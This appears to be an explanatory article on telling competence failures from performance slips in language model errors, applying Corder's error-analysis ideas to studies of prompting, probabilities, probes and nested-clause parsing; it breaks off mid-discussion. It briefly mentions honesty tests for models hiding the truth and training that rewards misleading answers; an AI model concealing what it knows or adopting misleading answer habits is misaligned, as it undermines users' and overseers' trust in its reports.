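# Competence failures and performance slips in language model errors

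## How linguists separate errors from mistakes

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. They sometimes answer questions wrongly, and the cause is seldom clear from the answer alone. A competence failure is a wrong answer the model gives because it never learned the relevant fact or lacks a reliable procedure for working with the facts it has. In a performance slip, the model answers wrongly despite having all the knowledge and skill the question requires.

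Teaching a model a new fact takes different training from getting it to use a fact it already has, so developers who misread the cause of an error can spend their effort on the wrong kind. Researchers who test models for honesty also need to tell the two cases apart, because a false answer isn't evidence that a model is hiding the truth if it never had the correct information.

The applied linguist S. Pit Corder drew this distinction for people learning foreign languages. In *The Significance of Learner's Errors* (1967), he proposed using "error" for a wrong form that reflects what a learner has not yet learned, and "mistake" for a slip by a learner who knows better. Corder's "error" corresponds to a competence failure and his "mistake" to a performance slip. The terms have caused some confusion because the two words mean much the same in everyday English.

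### Competence and performance

Corder's proposal rests on a distinction that the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in 1965. Competence is a speaker's knowledge of the words and rules of a language, which lets them form and understand sentences, including ones they have never heard before. Performance is what the speaker says on a given occasion, with any false starts. According to Fromkin, a linguist who studied slips of the tongue, an account of performance has to give the order in which things happen as a person speaks, but an account of competence can leave time out.

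All healthy adult native speakers make slips, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, which gives the example of someone who says "trucked two parks" when they mean "parked two trucks". The speaker has swapped the two stems but still followed English grammar, putting the past ending on the verb and the plural -s on the noun. Fromkin concluded from cases like this that performance follows rules closely even when it goes wrong. A slip can therefore be good evidence of the speaker's competence.

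By contrast, a learner who says "I buyed a new book", an example from the language-teaching website TeachingEnglish, does not know that "buy" has an irregular past tense. The cause is missing knowledge rather than a lapse, so rest will not correct the error.

### Corder's argument

When Corder wrote, linguists mostly explained learners' errors as interference from the habits of their mother tongue. They compared the two languages and listed the points where they expected learners to have trouble. Teachers were not much impressed, because they already knew where learners had trouble and saw many errors that the linguists had not predicted. Writers on teaching method held either that a perfect method would prevent errors, or that errors would always happen and teachers should get better at dealing with them. Neither group had much interest in what an error might reveal about the learner.

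Corder took his alternative from research on small children. When a two-year-old says "This mummy chair", adults hear a stage of development, not a failure. Researchers value such utterances as evidence because, as Corder argued following Brown and Fraser, a child who speaks correctly may only be repeating something, while a child who keeps producing a form that adults never use is probably following a rule. Corder then proposed, as a working hypothesis, that people learning a second language use at least some of the same strategies. At every point in the course they use a definite system, even though it is not yet the right one. He called the learner's knowledge of the language to date "transitional competence".

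Not every wrong form comes from that system, however. Native speakers often make slips in their own language because of memory lapses, tiredness or strong emotion. These slips reveal no defect in what they know, and speakers usually notice them at once and can correct them with some confidence. Learners are subject to the same conditions, so Corder thought it unreasonable to expect them not to slip. He called these unsystematic slips "mistakes" and dismissed them as having no significance for the process of learning. He used "errors" for systematic wrong forms, from which an investigator can reconstruct what the learner knows. Corder also thought that learners need to make errors, because doing so lets them test their guesses about the language.

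His example is an exchange between a mother and a small child. The mother asks whether Billy had his egg cut up for him at breakfast, and the child replies, "Yes, I showeds him." The mother asks, "You what?" and the child says, "I showed him." She repeats this as a question, and the child tries "I seed him." The mother supplies "you saw him" only after this, and the child repeats it.

Corder found that the child was testing three hypotheses in these few lines: how a past-tense verb agrees with its subject, what "show" and "see" mean, and how "see" forms its past. The child got a different amount of help with each. "You what?" signals that something is wrong but not what, so the child worked out alone that the stray -s should go. The child changed "show" to "see" after a stronger hint, when the mother repeated the doubtful verb. The mother supplied "saw" herself.

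A self-correction test asks speakers to check what they have produced without telling them what is wrong with it, and the mother's "You what?" comes close to one. By that test, "showeds" looks like a slip by a child who could produce the right ending. "Seed" looks like an error, with the regular past ending on a verb that does not take it, although the mother answered before the child could try again. Corder, however, read "showeds" as a hypothesis about agreement that the child tried and dropped. The exchange is too short to rule out either reading.

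Corder warned that it is difficult to tell a learner's mistake from an error, and that doing so calls for much more careful study than errors usually received. He also warned that a right answer doesn't prove the learner knows the rules. If the child had said "I saw him" straight away, nobody could have told whether the child had learned all three rules or had repeated a remembered sentence, and only a study that followed the child over time could settle it. A sentence that looks correct can even conceal an error. A learner who says "I want to know the English" may want to meet some English people, but more probably wants to learn the language, and only the situation shows which.

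In *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind*, Šekrst and Kovačić (2026) apply this second warning to students who let a chatbot do their writing. Such students can hand in polished English without improving their own competence.

### Error analysis as a procedure

The 1967 paper offers a distinction but no real method for applying it. Corder set out a procedure in 1974, and the field of error analysis developed around it. Picot's thesis on classifying learners' vocabulary errors lists the steps: collect samples of a learner's language, identify the errors, describe them, explain how they arose, and evaluate how serious they are.

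Researchers can collect what learners say or write of their own accord, or they can set a task that draws language out of them, which linguists call elicitation. Corder distinguished clinical elicitation, which gets the learner to produce language of any sort, for instance in an interview or a composition, from experimental elicitation, which targets a particular feature. For example, a researcher might show a series of pictures that the learner can hardly describe without the past tense. The choice of method affects the findings. LoCoco reported in 1976 that free compositions, translations and picture compositions yield different numbers and kinds of errors.

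Some researchers distrust set tasks. Frith, in *Interlanguage Theory*, held that learners need the chance to speak naturally if anyone is to judge the system they control, and that multiple-choice answers reveal little about creative use of the language. But learners who speak freely can avoid whatever they find hard. The textbook *Language Learning and Teaching* describes a 1974 study by Schachter in which Japanese speakers learning English made far fewer errors on relative clauses than some Persian speakers did, largely because the Japanese speakers avoided these clauses. A simple count of errors would have ranked the wrong group higher. An elicitation task makes avoidance harder, but the resulting performance is less natural.

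Identifying an error is often difficult. The analyst has to work out what the learner meant, by asking if possible and otherwise from the context, and then decide whether the form is wrong. In 1991 Lennon classed about 30 per cent of the suspected errors in the speech of advanced German learners of English as borderline, and a panel of nine educated native speakers could not agree on them. In 1969 Dušková had put the doubtful cases at no more than 4 per cent. Picot links the gap to Lennon's use of spoken material. Picot prefers written samples because writers have time to catch their own slips, so the wrong forms that remain are more likely to be errors.

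Description states how the learner's sentence differs from the correct one: something is missing, superfluous, wrongly chosen or out of order. "Does John can sing?" has a superfluous "does". Explanation is harder because it requires inferring why the learner made the error. Brown (2000), in *Contrastive Analysis, Interlanguage, and Error Analysis*, infers that a learner who asks this question probably has a rule that every English verb needs "do" to form a question. This inference is persuasive but not certain, and other cases are less clear. In *Errors in English*, Sercombe, who worked on the English of Malay-speaking pupils, quotes the linguist Carl James's view that analysts can rarely trace an error to a single cause with confidence.

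To separate errors from mistakes, analysts have relied mainly on frequency and self-correction. Frequency is easier to apply. A form that a learner repeatedly gets wrong is an error, while a single wrong instance among many right ones is a mistake. For example, one sentence in Picot's thesis wrongly pairs "competence error" with "mistake" and "performance error" with "error". The sentences after it use the terms correctly, so by the frequency test this is clearly a mistake.

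It is harder to tell an error from a mistake when a learner is only sometimes wrong. Brown imagines a learner who sometimes says "John cans sing" and sometimes "John can sing", which is not enough evidence to decide. If the same learner also says "John wills go" and "John mays come", an error becomes the better diagnosis, because the extra -s appears across a class of verbs. Even so, Brown allows that a few correct instances may mean the learner is close to sorting these verbs out, and competence may itself vary from one context to another.

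Under the self-correction test, a mistake is something speakers can correct once someone points it out, and an error is something they cannot. *Language Learning and Teaching* presents this test with a reference to James's *Errors in Language Learning and Use* (1998). According to *How Systematic and Random Are Errors and Mistakes in Texts* (Thouësny, 2014), Ellis suggested in 1997 that researchers apply it by having learners edit their own work. A successful correction is some evidence that the right form was available to the learner. Failure to correct is harder to interpret, because the learner may lack the form or may simply not have spotted the problem, and the textbook acknowledges that the analyst then still cannot tell whether it was an error or a mistake.

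Corder's own finer classification, from 1974, also turns on what learners can do about their wrong forms:

| Stage | What the learner has | What the learner can do about a wrong form |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-systematic | No awareness of the rule | Cannot explain it |
| Systematic | A wrong rule, which may last through years of teaching | Can explain the rule, cannot correct the form |
| Post-systematic | The right rule, which the learner applies inconsistently | Can explain the rule that the form breaks |

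Post-systematic errors are close to what Corder had called mistakes in 1967, and not everyone agrees that analysts may ignore them. Ellis and Barkhuizen argued in 2005 that a learner who gets the past tense right only some of the time has not yet made it automatic, and that it is reasonable to say the learner has not fully acquired it until they use it as accurately as a native speaker. Picot sides with them and counts errors and mistakes together. Part of the dispute is over what "knowing" a form means. If it means being able to produce the form, one correct use in the right circumstances is strong evidence that the learner knows it. If it means producing the form reliably, occasional but persistent slips are themselves a shortfall in competence, which makes Corder's distinction between errors and mistakes less clear.

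### How a language model produces an answer

Applying these ideas to language models requires a rough picture of how the models work. A model consists largely of weights, often many billions of numbers that determine how it turns input text into output. Training sets their values. In the main stage, pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text and predicts the next token at each point. A token is a word or part of one. Šekrst and Kovačić give the example of "unforgettable", which splits into "un", "forgett" and "able". An automatic procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to give the token that actually came next a higher probability. Whatever the model has learned about grammar, facts or arithmetic is in the weights, which are the closest thing it has to competence.

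In ordinary use the weights stay fixed. A user supplies a prompt, the text the model is to respond to, and the model builds its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a score *z* for every token it could produce and converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

The program then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Drawing tokens this way is called sampling, and the temperature, *T*, controls how often the program picks lower-scoring tokens. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, the right one with a score of 2 and a wrong one with a score of 1. The program draws the right token about 73 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, 88 per cent at 0.5 and 62 per cent at 2.

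The same model can answer the same question rightly and wrongly within a minute, without any change to its weights. Šekrst and Kovačić stress that right and wrong outputs come from the same process, and that a wrong one can be just as fluent and confident. To diagnose a wrong answer, a researcher can put the same question to a model a thousand times, each time in a fresh conversation, and study the spread of answers. Corder could not do this with his learners, because a person would remember the question.

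Many models also write out reasoning, called thinking, before the final answer. This lets the model work in steps and revise, much as writing gives a learner more time than conversation does.

Pretraining alone produces a model that continues text but may not answer questions helpfully, so developers train it further. They may show it examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a person or an automatic grader scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This later training affects both what the model can do and how it responds. If graders reward the wrong thing, the model can develop a trained habit, which is a wrong or misleading way of answering even though the model is able to do better.

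Tiredness and strong emotion, Corder's main examples of what makes people slip, have no obvious counterpart in language models. A model's performance does vary with the wording of the prompt, the randomness of sampling and how much the model reasons before answering. Elicitation means changing such conditions to bring out what a model can do, for example by rewording the question, adding worked examples or allowing more reasoning.

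### Three causes of a wrong answer

Suppose someone asks a model how old Marie Curie was when she received her first Nobel Prize, and it answers 34 instead of 36. The model may have a knowledge gap because it never learned the year of her birth or the year of the prize. It may have a skill gap, meaning it has both dates but no reliable procedure for calculating an age from them. Or it may have the dates and the procedure but have misapplied them this time, which is the only one of the three cases that counts as a performance slip.

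One can narrow the possibilities further by asking the model for the two dates separately, giving it the dates and asking for the age, and rephrasing the original question. If the model gives the right dates and reliably calculates ages from dates it is given, misapplication becomes the most likely cause.

Corder's link between missing competence and systematic errors suits grammar better than single facts, because a learner without the right grammatical rule tends to follow a wrong one. A model that never learned Curie's year of birth may produce 1859 in one sample and 1871 in the next. Brown counts random guesses as mistakes, along with slips, so that definition would class these answers as failures of performance, even though the model lacked the knowledge to answer correctly.

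## The view that wrong answers often hide what the model knows

Researchers often suspect that a language model has only memorised a correct answer, but they rarely suspect that a model that answers wrongly had the ability to answer correctly. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, the philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2024) see this asymmetry as a bias. Psychologists allow for both possibilities in people. A student may pass an exam by cheating, for example, or know the material well but panic and fail. Millière and Rathkopf trace the one-sided treatment of models to a reasonable worry about crediting machines with human qualities, but they argue that researchers cannot correct one bias by adopting the opposite one.

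Millière and Rathkopf define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Neither definition mentions what a model "knows". On these definitions, a wrong answer is good evidence of missing competence only if the conditions were close to ideal. They call causes of failure that are not part of the ability being tested "auxiliary factors". They claim only that failure, like success, is evidence that later findings can overturn, not that a model is competent whenever it fails.

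Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deflating Deflationism* that a failure shows a model lacks an ability only if no equally good explanation is compatible with the model having that ability. Their example is that language models have had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", with no direct access to the letters. They therefore compare the failure to a limit of perception, which provides little evidence about the model's ability to reason.

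### Three kinds of interference

Millière and Rathkopf distinguish three kinds of auxiliary factor. One is task demands, which are the abilities a test requires besides the one it targets. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model distinguishes grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, and asks it which of two sentences is better. To reply correctly, the model has to know the grammar, interpret the question and answer in the right format. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, imagine a model that never saw the word "grammatical" in training. It could have learned as much about sentence structure as any other model, but it could not answer "Is this sentence grammatical?"

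Limits on computation are another factor. Current language models can do only a limited amount of computation before each token, and theoretical work shows that they can't solve many problems that take a long chain of steps if they have to answer at once. Thinking before answering eases this limit. Millière and Rathkopf also describe an experimental model, Huginn-0125, that can repeat its internal computation before producing a token. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because the ___ were too big. With the same question and weights, the model favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more.

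Finally, one mechanism inside a model can disrupt another. In 2022 Nanda and colleagues studied a small network as it learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, so that 9 plus 5 makes 2. The network memorised answers early in training and later formed a general method. For a time the memorised answers interfered with the method, so the network gave wrong answers to new sums even though it contained a correct procedure. Its results on new sums improved once further training cleared the memorised answers away.

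### Asking a model and reading its probabilities

Most of the evidence on task demands comes from grammar, because a model's probabilities give researchers a way to test grammar without asking the model anything. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the tokens before it:

*P*(sentence) = *p*(*t*₁) × *p*(*t*₂ | *t*₁) × *p*(*t*₃ | *t*₁, *t*₂) × …

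"Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" are what linguists call a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one word. If a model gives "has" a much higher probability than "have" after "Every child", and gives "studied" a similar probability in both sentences, the grammatical sentence is more probable overall.

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared this direct reading with three ways of asking: a short question, an instruction to a "helpful writing assistant", and a longer question that put more text between the sentence and the answer. They tested three Flan-T5 models, with 80 million to 3 billion weights, and three of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models, in four experiments:

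| Task | Material |
|---|---|
| Predict the last word of a text | 384 simple factual sentences and 222 news items |
| Choose the more plausible last word ("The archer released the arrow" or "interview") | 395 pairs |
| Judge one sentence at a time | 735 minimal pairs from two grammar test sets |
| Choose the better of two sentences | The same 735 pairs |

In the last experiment, Hu and Levy showed a model both sentences about the child, numbered 1 and 2, and asked which was better English. They compared the probabilities of the replies "1" and "2", averaging over both orders of the sentences so that a preference for one number could not affect the result. A model that guessed would score 50 per cent.

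The direct reading gave the best score in nearly every case, with a few exceptions. For example, the smallest Flan-T5 model predicted last words best when the prompt was phrased as an instruction. Asking worked better when the model saw both sentences together than when it judged them one at a time, at least for models that scored above chance. The two methods agreed less on individual items as the task and the prompt moved further from plain next-word prediction.

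A small trial in Mandarin Chinese with one GPT-3.5 model gave the opposite result. The model chose the right sentence from a pair about 80 per cent of the time when asked, but only 60 per cent when its choice was judged by which sentence it gave the higher probability. Hu and Levy suggested that a model optimised for English had benefited from the extra Chinese text in the prompt. If so, measuring probabilities directly can also understate what a model can do.

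Hu and Levy proposed that if the distinction between competence and performance applies to language models, competence lies in the probabilities a model gives to sentences and performance in what it does when prompted. They were responding in part to the linguist Roni Katzir, who holds that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence. Under their proposal, a model's failure to answer a question about grammar does not prove that it lacks the grammar.

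However, the measure is lenient. A pair counts as right no matter how small the difference in probability, even though the model might almost never write either sentence. A right answer shows only that the model gives the correct form a higher probability, whereas Ellis and Barkhuizen expected a learner who has fully acquired the past tense to use it reliably.

### Smaller models and fairer comparisons

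Young children often fail a test because they misunderstand the question or cannot keep all the information in mind, and these demands affect them more than older children. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) predicted the same pattern for weaker models. They tested 13 models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, none of which had been trained further to act as chatbots. For word prediction and grammar, they compared asking the model directly with reading the probabilities it assigns. For number patterns and trick questions, they compared having the model write out an answer with having it choose between fixed options. In one trick question, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, although $3 comes to mind first.

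Models generally scored lower on the more demanding version, and the gap tended to be smaller for larger models. This trend was statistically significant for number patterns, word prediction and, narrowly, grammar, but not for the trick questions. Hu and Frank also tested one model on number patterns and word prediction at ten points in its training, and both abilities appeared earlier on the less demanding version. So the size or stage of training at which a model seems to acquire an ability depends partly on the test.

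Unequal test conditions can also distort comparisons between models and people. In 2022 Lakretz and colleagues reported that people did better than language models on nested sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", where "are" has to agree with the distant "keys". Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none. He added a few worked examples to the prompt to give the models a similar introduction. Millière and Rathkopf report that the models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had been given.

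### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Critics of probability comparison object that people can judge a single sentence without seeing a second one beside it. If probability reflected grammar, they argue, some threshold should separate good sentences from bad ones. Hu and colleagues reply that a sentence's probability also depends on how likely anyone is to want to say it:

*P*(*s*) = Σ *P*(*s* | *m*, *g*) *P*(*g* | *m*) *P*(*m*)

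Here *s* is the sentence, *m* is a possible message, and *g* records whether the speaker expressed the message grammatically. The sum runs over all messages and both values of *g*. GPT-2, an early language model, gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", because people seldom talk about several moons. A single probability threshold for grammaticality would therefore fail even for a model with perfect grammar. A minimal pair avoids this problem by keeping the message nearly constant, so most of the remaining difference in probability is due to grammar. Hu and colleagues confirmed their predictions on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. Their defence covers only closely matched pairs and offers little guidance on how to interpret the probability of a sentence on its own.

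Part of the 2023 result reverses in larger models. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested 21 models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion weights on 1,048 minimal pairs. Models with fewer than 70 billion weights did better when measured by their probabilities, while models at or above that size did better when asked. Both methods showed high accuracy but often disagreed about which pairs a model got right. Their agreement was about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

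Song and colleagues also examined whether a model's replies draw on its own probabilities. If they do, the replies should match those probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a near-twin, such as a model that differs only in the random numbers used to start its training. The researchers found no such advantage for grammar or word prediction. They acknowledge that a null result cannot rule out the effect in other models. If the result holds, though, it is a problem for Hu and Levy's proposal, because a wrong reply may reflect different knowledge from the start rather than a slip. A model could then write grammatical sentences and still have a gap in what it has learned about grammar as a subject. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) likewise treats the ability to judge whether sentences are grammatical as separate from having the grammatical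 distinction itself.

Jennifer Hu is an author of most of these studies, so an independent test is valuable. In *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, Pasternak (2026) made the comparison for emphasis instead of grammar. If someone asks who Phil gave a book to, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a good answer, but "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. Pasternak wrote 282 such pairs, marked the emphasis in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics, and tested 17 models with 600 million to 35 billion parameters.

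Every model scored above chance when judged by the probabilities it gave the two sentences. The smaller models did better on this measure than when asked to choose between the sentences, while several larger models did much better when asked. The highest score, 95.3 per cent, came from the largest Gemma 4 model. Pasternak's explanation is that models seldom emphasise a word unprompted, so both sentences are improbable as output and comparing their probabilities becomes unreliable. When the sentences are part of the question, how unlikely the model is to write them no longer matters.

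If this explanation is right, replacing the usual markers with random strings of symbols should lower scores with both methods, but more so with probability, because a model is even less likely to produce such strings. Pasternak tested this and found that scores fell as predicted. The difference remained after Pasternak adjusted for some models' higher starting scores. Asking the model to choose now beat measuring probability in twelve combinations of model and prompt, up from five. Pasternak concludes that neither method is the one correct measure of competence, and compares probabilities to producing language and prompts to understanding it.

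Researchers can also bypass the output and examine a model's internal activity. In *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, He, Nie and colleagues (2024) trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones using only a model's internal values as it read them. On syntax the probes scored 97 per cent, while the models scored 56.1 per cent when asked. The probabilities the models assigned to the sentences generally gave results in between, so He and colleagues argue that even these understate competence. They also found that training a model to follow instructions improved its answers to questions about grammar but left the probe results almost unchanged, which fits the idea that the information was there before the model could report it.

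However, a probe can find information that the model never uses. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) add in their textbook, *Agentic Large Language Models*, that a powerful probe may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer out of the model. To guard against this, He and colleagues lowered a probe's score if it also did well on random numbers, but that check does not show that the model uses the information. By Millière and Rathkopf's definition, unused information would not count as competence, because it gives the model no capacity to succeed at the task.

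### What counts as interference?

Hu and Frank admit that their notion of a task demand is informal. In a test of arithmetic, they treat larger numbers as part of the difficulty but a story around the sum as an added demand. This is sensible if the test is meant to measure calculation. A researcher testing whether a model can apply arithmetic to everyday problems would count understanding the story as part of the ability. What counts as interference therefore depends largely on which ability researchers choose to test, and they can reasonably choose differently. A dispute over letter puzzles arises from this choice, because one side regards counting as an outside demand.

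Millière and Rathkopf offer a less subjective criterion, under which the cause of a failure is auxiliary if it lies outside the parts of the system that produce success. The most direct way to apply this criterion is to look inside the model, but van Duijn and colleagues note that such research needs access to the weights and has mostly covered small models and narrow tasks.

The case for interference is strongest when a small model fails to answer a question about grammar, since the same model often shows the grammatical distinction when it isn't asked about it. Results from worked examples are harder to interpret, because the examples may bring out an ability the model already had, or the model may learn something from them. Hu and Levy themselves note that examples in a prompt give a model a chance to learn. Lampinen's comparison is still fair, because the people had training too, but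 it shows only that models can match people after similar preparation, not that they had the ability beforehand.

Thinking raises a similar difficulty. Carrying out the steps of a long calculation in order is arguably the skill itself, so a model that succeeds only with thinking has that skill only when it has room to think. Modular addition fits the idea of ideal conditions even less well, because the memorised answers were in the network's weights and removing them took more training rather than a better question. Even if the failure was in principle a performance slip, the remedy was the one a developer would use for a skill gap.

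The argument could also be used to excuse any failure, since a defender can always name some condition that was less than ideal. To guard against this, defenders should have to make a prediction that could turn out false, as Pasternak did with the random symbols and Hu and Frank did with model size. The "strawberry" explanation can be tested in the same way. If tokens are the cause, a model should count the r's more accurately when spaces separate the letters.

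## The view that wrong answers show what the model lacks

People who misread a difficult sentence often get it right when they try again. The linguist Roni Katzir argued in 2023 that language models don't recover this way. He was answering Steven Piantadosi's claim that language models are serious scientific theories of how people handle language. In Katzir's view, a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence. If so, every wrong answer from a model is a competence failure rather than a performance slip.

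Katzir's main example is a sentence with nested clauses, such as "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died". English grammar allows it, but readers get lost. Since the 1960s linguists have blamed working memory, because a reader has to hold three nouns in mind before reaching a verb. Ziv, Lan and colleagues, including Katzir, point out in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) that the difficulty grows with each added clause and can vary if the innermost noun is a pronoun. By contrast, speakers simply judge "John ate apple the" to be wrong, which suggests a rule rather than an overloaded memory.

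Katzir asked GPT-3.5 what the mouse did in "The mouse that the cat that the dog painted taught sang". The model answered that the meaning was impossible to determine, and gave the same answer when Katzir told it to think a bit longer. Katzir concluded that the model's knowledge was flawed. GPT-4 seemed to handle such sentences, but on this view that means only that its competence was better. The argument has some force, because the whole sentence is available to a model at every step, whereas a reader might forget the first noun.

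The test was weak, however, because telling a model to think longer does not necessarily give it more room to reason. GPT-3.5 answered the second request with another short reply and never worked through the sentence.

### What thinking changes

Ziv and colleagues repeat that there is no reason to expect more time or memory to change how models handle nested clauses. Researchers can test this claim with models that write out their thinking. In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) asked 31 models and a large group of people questions about seven kinds of difficult sentence. The people saw each word for 0.4 seconds, then had five seconds to answer, and were right 28.3 per cent of the time on average.

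One kind of sentence had doubly nested clauses, as in "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat". Another was a type of garden-path sentence, which readers tend to misread at first. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", readers take the deer to be what the man hunted until they reach "ran". The table gives the percentage of right answers without thinking and the change in percentage points with thinking. GPT-5 cannot switch thinking off, so the table compares its results at low and high effort.

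| Model | Nested clauses | Change with thinking | Garden path ("hunted the deer") | Change with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98 | 0 | 32 | +55 |
| Qwen-8B | 66 | +20 | 28 | −27 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 25 | +61 | 32 | −30 |
| Qwen-0.6B | 52 | −27 | 36 | −35 |

DeepSeek-7B's result on nested clauses is hard to reconcile with Katzir's premise, because the model failed on the structure Katzir chose but mostly succeeded when allowed to reason. The drops in accuracy on garden-path sentences are harder to interpret. Amouyal and colleagues count "no" as the right answer to "Did the man hunt the deer?", but the sentence does not say what he hunted, and a model that reasons about it may conclude that he was probably hunting the deer.

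Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, tested models on sentences with up to six nested clauses. The accuracy of models without thinking fell steadily, from about 80 per cent at one clause to between 24 and 52 per cent at six. Linguists attribute a similar gradual decline in people to memory. On the hardest questions, which ask what led to an action or followed from it, thinking raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score at six clauses from 18.0 to 58.8 per cent. Madhusudan and colleagues take the remaining errors as a sign of a basic limit on processing structure. But Claude with thinking scored only 73.3 per cent on these questions even with one nested clause, so much of the remaining difficulty probably lies in the questions.

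More thinking can also make a model's answers worse. When asked to count the people or things in a sentence, a simple task, DeepSeek and Claude sometimes reached the right number and then abandoned it after more thinking. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) describes 78 falsified definitions that both thinking models accepted, although at least one model without thinking rejected them. One definition omitted the condition that a computer loads pages into main memory only when something refers to them. Claude Opus 4.6 stated this condition in its thinking, then rated the incomplete definition correct. The model had the missing fact, so this looks like a performance slip, and Katzir's view does not allow for such slips.

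The premise is therefore false as a general claim about current models. But a failure that persists after a model has had plenty of room to think is better evidence of missing competence than a quick wrong answer.

### Right answers without the rule

Katzir's critics rely on the right answers a model gives under better conditions. But Corder warned that a correct form does not prove that the learner has the rule, and this applies to those answers as well. Madhusudan and colleagues tested for this by writing sentences with the same structure but an unlikely meaning. "The cat that the dog chased meowed" fits what usually happens, but "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail" does not. A reader who follows the grammar should do equally well on both.

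On the easiest questions, with one nested clause, Claude without thinking did almost equally well on likely and unlikely sentences. With six clauses, it scored 80.9 per cent on the likely sentences and 43.0 per cent on the unlikely ones. Many of its right answers evidently came from guessing what usually happens rather than from working out the sentence. With thinking, it scored 94.6 and 91.9 per cent, so the same model could follow the structure much better. The same guessing still appeared in other models' thinking. Gemini, for instance, chose a verb for a bicycle because it made sense with bicycles, although the grammar required another.

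A model may also state a rule correctly and then break it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) name this after Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not fit it, and then identified those lines as not rhyming.

Their argument starts from why exams work for people. People misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to expose the misunderstanding. Mancoridis and colleagues write an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that marks each possible example or definition as valid (1) or invalid (0), with *f*\* as the correct interpretation. A "keystone" is a smallest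 set of questions, *S*, that only people with the correct interpretation answer correctly throughout. A model has Potemkin understanding if

*f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, but *f* ≠ *f*\*

In other words, it passes a test that would prove understanding in a person, yet it does not have the concept.

The researchers used definitions as keystones for 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias. The seven models they tested gave correct definitions 94.2 per cent of the time. Whenever a model had defined a concept correctly, they asked it to classify possible examples of the concept, produce an example under set conditions, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit. Models failed 40 per cent of the time on each of the last two tasks. On classification they were wrong about 28 per cent of the time, which is reported as 0.55 on a scale where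 1 means guessing.

A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects to this scaling and halves all the rates. But Mancoridis and colleagues scaled only the classification results, so the 40 per cent figures should stand. The post is more convincing when it objects that students often memorise definitions they cannot apply, and that the study did not measure how often people fail the same tasks. Without that comparison, nobody knows whether a correct definition is a keystone for people. Mancoridis and colleagues acknowledge that one definition may not be enough, but when they also required correct classifications before crediting a model with the concept, its results on further examples improved only modestly.

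It is less clear whether the failures show a lack of competence. A model that has the definition of a concept but cannot apply it may lack a skill. Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models misapplied concepts consistently. They had each model write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query which of the two it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time, and the thinking model o3-mini less than 2 per cent. The researchers see such contradictions as a sign that a model has conflicting ideas of the same concept. But by the frequency test that linguists use, inconsistent application is at least as much a sign of slips as of a missing rule.

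In a further test, models wrote new questions related to ones they had got right, answered them, sometimes with a deliberate small error, and then graded the answers. Their grades were wrong about 31 per cent of the time. Thinking did not lower the rate, which was about 33 per cent for o3-mini and 23 per cent for GPT-4o. So a model can apply a concept consistently to its own examples and still fail to check its answers reliably.

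### The dispute over grammaticality judgments

In a 2023 study, Vittoria Dentella, Fritz Günther and Evelina Leivada asked three versions of GPT-3 whether each of 80 sentences was grammatically correct. The sentences covered eight features of English grammar. According to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), the models scored above chance but low overall, changed their answers when asked again, and tended to say "yes" whether or not a sentence was grammatical. People did not show this pattern. Dentella, Günther and Leivada concluded that the models failed to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences.

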